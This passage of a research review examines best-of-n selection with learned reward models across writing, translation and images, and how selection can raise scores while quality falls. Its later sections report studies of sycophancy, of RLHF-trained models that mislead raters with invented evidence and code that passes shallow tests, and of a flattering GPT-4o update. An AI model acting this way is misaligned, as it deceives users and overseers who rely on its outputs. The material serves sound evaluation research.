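WQRM's average depends heavily on its score on Synthetic Mirror. For that set, the researchers counted the published author's paragraph as better without having anyone compare the texts. Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, scores 100% on it without assessing quality. WQRM was trained on machine-written paragraphs and human corrections of them, so it may partly reward text for seeming less machine-made. Professional writers may well share that preference, but it would be an unreliable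 basis for choosing among many candidates that all come from a machine. WQRM's 72.6% on LAMP-test is more relevant to selection, because professionals ranked those texts and two thirds of the pairs contain only machine writing and machine edits.

WQRM performs at chance on LM Arena. The votes are noisy, and no model in the comparison reached 60%, but several general-purpose language models scored between 55 and 60%, so voters do share some preferences that WQRM misses. LitBench's model does slightly better than WQRM on LM Arena and about as well on Style Mimic, where people wrote both texts.

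WQRM did no better on StoryAlign's four-story test, where Xia and colleagues report that it chose correctly 24.0% of the time, just below chance. It scored 31% on items where fluency mattered most and 17% on items where coherence mattered most. This fits its training, since someone editing a single paragraph mostly improves sentences and has little reason to change the plot.

Scores also depend heavily on who supplies the labels. GPT-4o scored 66.3% on the same test, far above WQRM, but only 40.9% on the benchmark of Chakrabarty and colleagues, far below WQRM. For most StoryAlign items, four language models voted on the best story, and people then checked the result. The checkers may have accepted some choices they would not have made themselves, which would favor a model like GPT-4o over one trained to correct machine prose.

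Professionals and other readers can disagree about which text is better. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) asked 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers to compare human and machine-written excerpts. When the machine text came from ordinary prompting, the MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio of nearly eight, while the general readers rated the machine text higher in quality.

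The MFA-trained readers also agreed with one another about quality much more than general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If each side wins about half the time, these values correspond to agreement on about 70% and 54% of pairs. This may help explain why WQRM did well with professionals while LitBench's model did poorly with crowdworkers. Professionals' more consistent judgments are easier for a reward model to match, but other readers may not like the text it selects.

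### What written criteria leave out

The seven categories of edits suggest a simpler approach, in which a developer writes the professionals' complaints into a rubric, has a language model grade each candidate against it, and selects the candidate with the highest total. To measure what such a rubric would miss, Spangher and colleagues compared a model that receives only scores on written or programmed criteria with a full model that also receives the text and learns directly from people's choices.

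Their measure is the chance that a model ranks a successful text above an unsuccessful one. For upvotes on r/WritingPrompts it was 0.665 with criteria alone and 0.79 with the full model. Since guessing gives 0.5, the criteria captured

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.79 − 0.5) = 57%

of the preference that the full model could predict. Adding criteria would hardly help. Going from 8 to 144 raised the first figure from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that it would level off at 0.668.

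They found no such gap for best-of lists, which editors or judges compile. A rubric may therefore work better for matching an editor's taste than for predicting what a large crowd will enjoy. But even professionals can disagree about whether a story meets a given criterion. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports how well experts agreed when they judged 48 stories on one written criterion at a time. Kappa was 0.27 for coherence, 0.39 for plot structure, 0.44 for voice and 0.66 for theme.

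The part of the preference that the criteria miss affects which story is selected. Among human-written stories that answered the same prompt, the full model picked the readers' favorite 6 percentage points more often than the criteria did. When the two picked different stories, the full model's choice was the readers' favorite 1.5 times as often as the criteria's choice was.

Spangher and colleagues then had both models rank pools of mostly machine-written texts. On average, the full model's top-ranked text placed around the 70th percentile when ranked by the written criteria, but the top-ranked text by the criteria placed only around the 60th percentile in the full model's ranking. A random pick would average the 50th, so choosing the best of about 20 texts by the criteria gained little as measured by the full model. In stories, the criteria gave more weight to rising tension, payoff and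 dialogue, while the full model gave more to rhythm, subtext and voice. Stronger selection by the criteria would push stories further toward the first group of qualities and leave the second largely to chance.

No one judged the machine-written texts in that experiment, so the full model's ranking may be wrong too. The criteria came from automated searches and existing collections of written guidance, and a rubric that a professional wrote for the task might capture more.

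### One writer's test of a language-model grader

The simplest alternative to a trained reward model is to ask a language model which candidate is best. In *On Slop*, Kirchner (2026) tried this on a paragraph from an earlier blog post written with AI help. A language model wrote five new versions from a bullet-point summary, and a grader chose one. Kirchner found the original paragraph better than the chosen version, which opened with "Here's the puzzle" and ended with "And yet there he is", stock dramatic phrases that many readers now associate with machine prose.

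This is one rater's opinion of one paragraph, and Kirchner compared the winner with the original, not with the other four versions. All five may have been worse than the original, in which case even a perfect grader could not have picked an improvement. Better evidence about the grader comes from a blind comparison of human-written text with a model's rewrites, in which Kirchner preferred the human text 90% of the time and the grader preferred it 5% of the time. GPT-4o performed similarly on Synthetic Mirror, where it chose the published author's paragraph in only 7.5% of pairs.

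Reversing such a grader's judgments would not make it a good selector. It would then score human text above machine text, but best-of-n usually chooses among machine-written texts only, and scoring human writing higher may not help it rank five machine-written paragraphs.

Kirchner had more success with narrower checks. A program counted stock phrases and other signs of machine style, several language-model critics each looked for one kind of faulty reasoning, and a writing model revised the sentences they flagged. In a blind test on 40 other paragraphs, Kirchner preferred the revised paragraphs about as often as the human originals. Kirchner was again the only rater and recognized some of the originals. With 40 comparisons, the standard error is about eight percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a true 60% preference for the human paragraphs.

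## Translations and images chosen by learned quality scores

Translation researchers have used learned scores to choose outputs from as many as 1,000 candidates, then had professionals mark every error in the chosen outputs. In some experiments selection clearly reduced the errors, and in others the score rose while the translations got worse. Image researchers use the same kind of selection but have had people check far fewer of the results.

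### Reranking and minimum Bayes risk decoding

The scorer in these experiments is a program called a translation metric. Older metrics such as BLEU count the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation, much as ROUGE does for summaries. Newer ones are neural networks, and most were trained on human ratings. Some compare the translation with a reference, while others use only the source sentence and the translation.

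Reranking is best-of-n with a reference-free metric as the reward model. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that needs a reference. Because a new sentence has none, MBR decoding scores each candidate using the others as references and picks the one with the highest average similarity to them.

Take a Chinese sentence that means roughly "The seller says not yet, it can ship in the afternoon", and suppose a model produces three translations:

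- A: The seller said it had not shipped yet and would go out in the afternoon.
- B: The seller said not yet, it will ship in the afternoon.
- C: The seller said it was out of stock but would ship in the afternoon.

| | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.9 | – | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | – | 0.65 |

MBR picks A. A reranker that overrates smooth English might pick C, which is wrong. MBR avoids C because the other candidates don't share its mistake, so it protects against mistakes the model makes rarely. It doesn't protect against common ones. If B had also described the item as out of stock, B and C would resemble each other most, and MBR would pick one of them.

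MBR's protection requires far more computation than reranking. With 1,000 candidates, MBR takes about a million comparisons, while reranking takes 1,000 scores. A larger n helps MBR by providing more candidates and making each candidate's average similarity less noisy.

Most translation studies compare the selected output with what the model produces without selection, using either beam search, which looks for a highly probable sentence, or greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word each time. Both usually give a better translation than one random sample, so they are harder to beat.

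### Crowd ratings and professional error marking

How good a selected translation seems can depend on who reads it. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested this on entries to the 2020 evaluation campaign of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). They used ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs, some by machines and some by people.

Professional translators marked up to five errors in each passage, giving each a category and a severity, under a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A major error adds 5 points, a minor error adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A passage too garbled to analyze gets 25 points, the worst possible score. Crowdworkers and other professionals rated the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6.

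Ten sets of translations make 45 pairs. The table shows how many of these pairs each group of raters put in the same order as the professional error marking. Random ordering would match the professional order for about half of them.

| Raters | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, 0–6 scale | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45, one tie |
| Crowdworkers, 0–6 scale | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
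| Official WMT ratings | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |

Professionals ranked the systems in nearly the same order with or without the error scheme, so the raters' expertise affected the ranking more than the method did. The official raters were crowdworkers for Chinese–English, who compared each translation with a human reference, and a mix of researchers and translators for English–German. The Chinese–English crowdworkers ranked a machine system first, ahead of both human translations, while the professionals ranked it seventh on either scale. Part of this gap arose because the professionals gave three ratings per passage and the crowdworkers gave only one.

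One English–German entry was a human translation that linguists had paraphrased as freely as possible. Professionals ranked it third, behind the two other human translations. Crowdworkers ranked it fifth, and it came last in the official ratings. The researchers conclude that crowdworkers favor literal translations that are easy to check. If so, crowdworkers could also underrate a selection method that finds good but unusual wording.

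Even with error marking, a study would need about 950 rated passages per system for English–German and 3,700 for Chinese–English to reproduce the full ranking with a correlation of 0.9.

### Selected translations under expert review

Three studies had people judge translations chosen by learned metrics. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, drew 1,000 samples per sentence and had professional translators judge the results. Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, also used professionals, and chose among 200 candidates for reranking and 50 for minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 128 samples from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and had raters mark errors in 400 passages for each of six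 language pairs.

In the table, the first number in each pair is the result without selection. BLEURT, COMET and MetricX are learned metrics that use a reference, and COMET-QE is a reference-free version of COMET. Severe errors are those that annotators marked as major or critical.

| Selection method | n | Learned metric | BLEU | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues: MBR with BLEURT, English–German | 1,000 | BLEURT 71.6 → 79.0 | 34.3 → 25.4 | Better: error score 2.03 → 1.66 |
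| Freitag and colleagues: reranking with COMET-QE, English–German | 1,000 | COMET-QE 36.0 → 60.6 | 34.3 → 20.1 | Worse: rating out of 6, 4.47 → 4.05 |
| Fernandes and colleagues: reranking with COMET-QE, English–Russian | 200 | COMET 0.54 → 0.62 | 23.9 → 20.3 | Worse: severe errors 288 → 334 |
| Fernandes and colleagues: reranking with a tuned combination, English–Russian | 200 | COMET 0.54 → 0.64 | 23.9 → 22.4 | Better: severe errors 288 → 186 |
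| Kovacs and colleagues: MBR with MetricX, metric scores averaged over 14 language pairs | 128 | MetricX 1.58 → 0.66 (lower is better) | 26.4 → 18.1 | No general gain; worse for Chinese–English |

In every row, the learned metric rose and BLEU fell whether or not the translations improved, so neither metric can separate the successes from the failures. In the first row, the drop in BLEU reflected new wording that professionals liked, while in the second, some of the selected translations contained crucial errors or were unrelated to the source.

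The first two rows come from the same pool of samples. Freitag and colleagues suggest that MBR did better because a sample unrelated to the source also differs from the other samples and so gets a low score. A reranker lacks this safeguard and depends entirely on how well its metric scores bad and unusual text. MBR with BLEURT was still far from human quality. A human translation had an error score of 0.39, so MBR with BLEURT closed a little over a fifth of the gap.

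Reranking by COMET-QE alone also did badly in the study by Fernandes and colleagues. It raised the COMET score on all four test sets but lowered the professionals' average rating on each, though in one case by only 0.01 points. Their tuned reranker combined four reference-free metrics with the translation model's probability, weighted to give the best COMET score on separate data. It raised the average rating on all four test sets, significantly on two.

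The quality of the candidates matters too. When Freitag and colleagues replaced their translation model with one a quarter the size, MBR still raised BLEURT slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5, but the professionals' rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, however, small models gained more from selection than large ones. This may be because Freitag and colleagues sampled from everything the model could produce, which for a weak model includes a lot of nonsense, while Fernandes and colleagues took their small models' candidates from beam search. A larger n is riskier if the extra candidates include more bad translations that the metric might overrate.

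None of the three teams had people rate the same method at several values of n. Freitag and colleagues did vary n, but they scored the results with BLEURT, the same metric that chose the translations. They found that 8 to 13 random samples were enough to beat beam search on this metric and that more than 1,000 would probably improve the score further.

### Metric bias

Kovacs and colleagues use the term "metric bias" to mean that selecting translations with a metric raises scores on that metric, and on others like it, by more than the translations improve. In their study, raters judged translations chosen with MetricX-QE, a reference-free version of MetricX, to be worse than those from greedy decoding, even though the chosen translations scored higher on six other learned metrics. Evaluating with a second metric is therefore not necessarily fair, though researchers had often assumed it was.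 A gold reward model that shares its proxy's errors has the same problem, but here people had also judged the selected outputs.

In the seller example, which comes from the study's data, MBR with either MetricX or another learned metric chose a translation in which the seller doesn't "have it in stock yet". The rater gave this translation a 10-point penalty for inaccuracy, while the greedy translation had only a 1-point fluency error. Across the study, selecting by a single metric generally made translations more fluent in the languages with the most training data, but less accurate for most language pairs.

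Earlier studies may have found larger gains because older translation models often wrote clumsy sentences, and a metric could help by choosing a smoother one. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, and raters preferred them to the human references, so there was less to improve and the metric's errors had more effect. If this explanation is right, selection by a single metric helps even less with the stronger models of 2026.

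The metrics' scores also correlated weakly with the raters' scores. For English–German, MetricX-QE had a rank correlation of 0.05 with the raters' error scores, so it ordered only about 52% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties. For Chinese–English, the correlation was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Many of these translations had already been selected by some metric, and correlations are lower among top candidates, so MetricX-QE would probably do better on ordinary samples.

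Combining metrics worked better. For each metric, Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates from best to worst, then chose the candidate with the best average rank. With a broad set of metrics, this gave significantly better translations than greedy decoding. In the seller example, two other metrics gave the out-of-stock translation low scores, which kept the combination from choosing it. As with averaged reward models, an error shared by all the metrics would still affect the choice. Only one rater scored each translation, so the study can't show how much its result depends on individual raters' standards.

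In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), the WMT organizers ranked that year's entries by automatic metrics but cautioned that the ranking may favor systems that use reranking or MBR. They left the official ranking to human evaluation.

The same caution applies to the most detailed recent data on large n. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) generated 1,024 candidates per sentence and measured how many each sentence needed to get 95% of its total gain. With one of their models, about 60% of sentences had reached that point by n = 128, while the rest kept improving. Sentences gained more when the translation model was uncertain about them, but its uncertainty poorly predicted how many candidates they needed. The researchers measured all of these gains with a version of COMET, which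 they also used for MBR selection, and they reranked with a closely related metric. The gains at large n could therefore be partly metric bias, as they acknowledge for MBR.

### Image scorers trained on preferences

Image generators start from random noise, so a developer can change the noise to get many pictures for one prompt. The oldest scorers used to choose among them capture only part of what people like. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and the Aesthetic Score predicts from the picture alone how people would rate its looks.

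In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead trained a reward model on general preferences. Annotators rated how well each picture matched the prompt, how realistic and undistorted it was, and whether it was harmless. They then ranked the four to nine pictures for each prompt, which produced about 137,000 pairs. ImageReward matched human preferences on 65.1% of unseen pairs, against 57.4% for the Aesthetic Score and 54.8% for CLIPScore. Two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time, so by this measure the model was about as good as another annotator.

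The team then tested selection from pools of 9, 25 and 64 images per prompt. Three annotators ranked the top three images from each scorer. On average, ImageReward's selections beat random ones 77% of the time, compared with 69% for CLIPScore and 70% for the Aesthetic Score.

An accuracy of 65.1% implies a correlation of about 0.46 in the Gaussian model. With that correlation, a picture from the top three would beat a random one about 63% of the time in a pool of 9, 70% in a pool of 25 and 75% in a pool of 64. The reported average is above all three figures, so there is no sign that ImageReward failed at these pool sizes. However, the win rate could still have fallen between pools of 25 and 64 without the average showing it. The pictures also came from early generators, which often distorted hands and left out objects, so a scorer had many obvious faults to avoid.

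### Search against one image scorer

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, searched for good starting noise for FLUX.1-dev, a strong image generator at the time. Their simplest method was best-of-n. They used enough compute for about 96 candidates on each of 200 varied prompts, then rated the selected images with every scorer and a language model that graded them out of 100.

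| Scorer used for selection | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Language-model grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| All three, by average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Selecting images by either the Aesthetic Score or CLIPScore lowered the other score, but only by about 2%. Ma and colleagues explain that the Aesthetic Score favors highly stylized pictures that drift from the prompt, while CLIPScore favors a literal match over looks. The language model's grade rose in every case, and it was highest when images were chosen by average rank, the method that worked for translations.

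The damage was clearer on a test of whether pictures show the right colors, shapes, textures, positions and numbers of objects. Choosing by the Aesthetic Score lowered five of the six measures, and the texture score fell from 0.63 to 0.58. Combining scorers helps only if each measures something the task requires. Adding the Aesthetic Score to the combined ranking made it worse than ImageReward alone on all six measures.

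Each of these tables uses only one amount of search, so they don't show where a decline would begin. In a separate experiment with simpler generators, Ma and colleagues increased the search, choosing pictures by how confidently a classifier recognized the requested object. The pictures became more alike as the search increased, until variety collapsed. Making small changes to promising noise, instead of drawing new noise each time, reduced the problem. Training a generator against a scorer carries a similar risk. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports that training against PickScore, another preference scorer, tends to lower image quality.

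No people judged the pictures in those tables. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* did use human judges, but only to check whether a picture showed what the prompt asked for. It compared the best of 16 pictures, chosen by a model that reads images and text, with a single picture from a generator improved by reinforcement learning. In the first human check, the selected pictures were correct 5.5 percentage points less often. There was no difference under an automatic judge similar to the model that chose the pictures, because that judge accepted more of the model's mistakes. Under a judge similar to the reward used in the reinforcement learning, the gap was about twice as large as in the human check. Metric bias can therefore favor either method, depending on which one's scoring model the judge resembles.

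No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people which selected images they like at several values of n. The closest human evidence still comes from ImageReward, which used three pool sizes.

### What raters can notice in translations and pictures

A professional translator can separate changes in fluency from changes in accuracy, which an overall preference would combine. In Chinese–English user reviews, Kovacs and colleagues found that selection with MetricX cut the fluency error score from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy error score from 1.23 to 2.36, and the total error score rose from 2.28 to 2.93. A reader who knows no Chinese would probably prefer the selected translations, because they would notice the better English but miss most of the new mistakes.

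Anyone can compare a picture with its prompt. Two labelers in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* agreed on 98 of 100 pictures when they only had to say whether each was correct. ImageReward's annotators had to decide which picture was better overall, and agreed on about two thirds of pairs. Some of their disagreement reflects real differences in taste, which training annotators to use an error scheme would not remove.

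Raters making an overall choice between pictures also weigh appeal and faithfulness to the prompt together. If heavier selection produces more striking pictures that more often leave out an object, raters who care about both may hardly change their preference, and a study that records only the preferred picture would miss the shift. Asking separately whether each picture is correct and how appealing it is would reveal the shift, much as error categories do for translation. The loss of variety that Ma and colleagues found is harder to detect, because raters who see one selected picture per prompt can't tell that the next user would get nearly the same one.

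## Errors that human judges reward

If raters favor outputs with a particular flaw, such as smooth English that hides a mistranslation, a reward model trained on their choices will score those outputs highly, and best-of-n will select more of them as n grows. Similar raters who then evaluate the selected outputs will also approve of them, so the human agreement rate stays high or rises while the outputs get worse.

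When human raters reward the same errors as the learned reward, they don't notice the resulting overoptimization, and collecting more of their judgments doesn't reveal it. This is called hidden overoptimization. It also occurs when a gold reward model shares its proxy's errors.

### An example with two traits

Suppose a language model comments on people's business plans. Each comment has a real quality from 0 to 10. A few comments include an invented market figure that supports the plan, and raters who don't check the figure score these comments far too high.

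| Kind of comment | Share of samples | Real quality | Appeal added by the flaw | Raters' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Excellent | 10% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Flawed | 1% | 2 | 7 | 9 |

The reward model has learned the raters' scores exactly, including their preference for flawed comments, so best-of-n picks a flawed comment whenever the candidates include one. This happens with probability 1 − 0.99^n. The win rates below compare the selected comment with one random sample and count ties as half a win. The informed judge knows which figures are invented.

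| n | Selected comment is flawed | Average raters' score | Average real quality | Win rate, raters | Win rate, informed judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.3 | 5.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 4% | 6.2 | 5.9 | 63% | 60% |
| 16 | 15% | 7.7 | 6.6 | 87% | 73% |
| 64 | 47% | 8.5 | 5.2 | 97% | 50% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 9.0 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The real quality of the selected comment peaks at about n = 16. By n = 64 it is no better than a random comment, yet raters prefer it 97% of the time. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because the reward model and the raters agree on every pair.

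Results can also mislead when only some raters notice the errors. If 30% of the raters in the test recognized that the figures were invented, the measured win rate would be 83% at both n = 16 and n = 64. Stronger selection would seem to do no harm, even though all the real gain had disappeared.

The decline in this example depends on the flaw being rare, very appealing and harmful. Suppose instead that quality and the flaw are independent, normally distributed and add equally to the raters' score. If the flaw does no other harm, best-of-64 still raises quality by 1.65 standard deviations, compared with 2.34 if raters ignored the flaw. Selection makes the output worse only if the flaw takes away more quality than it adds in appeal. Measurement is therefore needed to tell whether a shared error only reduces the gain from selection or makes the output worse.

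### Sycophancy under best-of-n

Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the best-studied of the errors that human judges reward. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested how best-of-n selection affects it.

Researchers first used training data to test whether people favor responses that match the user's beliefs. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then used these features to predict which response people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

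The selection test used the reward model from Claude 2's training to choose among 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3. That reward model was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. The table compares the results with those of the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2.

| Form of sycophancy | What the model does | Best-of-n, up to n = 32 | Reinforcement learning |
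|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Praises a text more if the user likes it | No fall reported | Rose |
| Answer | Changes its answer to fit the user's guess | Fell | No rise reported |
| Mimicry | Repeats the user's mistake about who wrote a poem | Fell | Rose |

More selection therefore reduced two of the three forms, which is evidence that selecting for what raters like does not always increase flattery. Raters also like truthful answers, and in these tests that preference was often stronger.

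Sharma and colleagues also ran the selection with a "non-sycophantic" version of the reward model. They made it by adding a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for accurate answers regardless of the user's opinions and the assistant agreed. This version consistently selected less sycophantic responses than the ordinary one, so better candidates were available in this respect than those the ordinary model selected. A fall in sycophancy as n grows therefore shows that selection helps, but selection with the ordinary model may still miss part of the possible improvement.

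A third test compared persuasive falsehoods with truthful replies. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, a language model instructed to deceive wrote 4,096 responses, and a reward model picked the highest-scoring one. The Claude 2 reward model scored the selected responses above a bare "I don't think that's right" for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

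Five crowdworkers then compared each falsehood with an explained correction, without looking anything up. They usually chose the correction, but did so less often as the misconceptions got harder. The paper plots how often they chose the falsehood but gives no percentages, describing it as "a non-negligible fraction of the time". The crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else and had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement, so their mistakes were due more to well-written arguments than to flattery.

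The researchers ranked a misconception as more difficult if Claude 2 rated it more likely to be true, so the hardest group includes debatable claims, such as that we are living through an epidemic of sleep loss. Some of the choices counted as errors may therefore have been reasonable.

Finally, the researchers used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among all 4,096 responses from the deceptive model, a few of which were truthful despite the model's instructions. Selection reduced sycophancy overall. For the hardest misconceptions, however, about 75% of the selected responses were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that picked a truthful response whenever there was one. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model ranked a sycophantic response above every truthful one available.

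### Mistakes hidden by a confident tone

Raters can also reward a confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and a second group mark each text for ten kinds of error. They estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of information supplied in the request lowered it much less.

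These estimates rely on crowdworkers to find the errors, so Hosking and colleagues tested how well crowdworkers do this. They instructed several language models to write in either an authoritative or a cautious tone, collected 1,500 texts, and carefully checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors and misstatements than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in assertive texts than in cautious ones.

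The cautious texts had fewer factual errors than texts written without any instruction about tone, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Because of the tone, crowdworkers thought the cautious texts had more errors. The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the texts themselves, which could have biased their counts, but the bias would have to be large to reverse which group had more errors.

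Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Good texts may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show how much the tone affected the ratings. If the same correlation held among samples for one prompt, and a reward model reproduced the ratings exactly, the sample it chose from 64 would be about 1.6 standard deviations more assertive than average. Raters would then be checking assertive text, the kind in which they miss the most errors.

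### Training that raised approval without correctness

The clearest measurements of human approval rising without a matching rise in quality come from training, not from best-of-n. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. Both tasks have answer keys, so the researchers could check whether the raters' judgments were correct.

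Two of the three rewards were reward models for question answering, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. The third, for programming, was a rule that rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. They had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. For 250 questions per task, they judged outputs produced before and after training, without knowing which were which.

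| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the second, raters chose between two possible answers and were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

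The trained model supported wrong answers with more believable invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programs it wrote were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often when they were wrong. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore probably caused the problem.

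Best-of-n is less able than training to find unusual ways to win over judges. Training can make a model produce arguments it would almost never have written before, but best-of-n can make any kind of output at most n times as common. For example, an argument that appears once in 10,000 samples would appear at most 64 times in 10,000 after best-of-64.

In the second case above, though, raters already accepted 41% of wrong answers before training. Suppose a reward model predicted their verdicts perfectly, and each wrong answer to a question independently had a 41% chance of convincing them. If both candidates were wrong, best-of-2 would then return a convincing one 65% of the time (1 − 0.59²), which is as high as the rate after training. Real candidates resemble one another and real reward models make mistakes, so the increase would be smaller. Selection might also find more correct answers,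 if those convince raters more often than wrong ones do. But a wrong answer that convinces raters would do so whether it came from training or selection.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of the failure.

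OpenAI trained the update using reinforcement learning with several rewards, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and does not say how much the ratings contributed on their own.

The tests before release had the same problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behavior was "slightly off", but no test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, began withdrawing it within days, and later called the release the wrong decision.

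User approval was therefore used both as part of the reward and to test the result, so the test could not independently check the reward. The expert testers noticed more, perhaps because they spent longer with the model and compared it with a written description of how it should behave. But their doubts were vague, and a company that held back every update over such doubts would release very little. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy directly and let qualitative concerns block a release.

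### How strongly people prefer agreement

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people prefer agreeable responses, though how strongly varies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that in three collections of human comparisons, the preferred response was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Agreement was often appropriate, because many users had made valid claims.

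When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, however, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on who the judges are, what they see and what kind of judgment researchers request.

Selection can amplify even a weak preference. In the Gaussian model, with ties counted as half, a difference of 8.6 points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13 between preference and agreeableness. Choosing the best of 64 responses with a reward model that reproduced these preferences would give responses about 0.3 standard deviations more agreeable than average. For the invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, the same calculation gives about 0.8 standard deviations. These figures are rough because the two responses in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different models,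 which differ in many other ways.

Live conversations show a clearer preference. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging assistant tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. A single overall vote combines these two reasons, and a reward model trained on such votes would learn mostly from people's sense of being understood.

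However, people may not want ever more flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one language model, which differed in their instructions. The ordinary version had no special instructions and kept 59.6% accuracy on factual questions when a simulated user argued for wrong answers. An "objective" version kept 81.9%, and a strongly sycophantic version kept 8.7%. Separately, 200 people discussed policy with the model. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

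A reward model trained on those ratings would tend to penalize the most accurate assistant but would have little reason to favor extreme flattery over the ordinary amount. The example above, by contrast, sets no limit on how much of the pleasing flaw is rewarded. However, Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed. People may have disliked how the objective assistant disagreed, in which case a more tactful one could be both accurate and popular.

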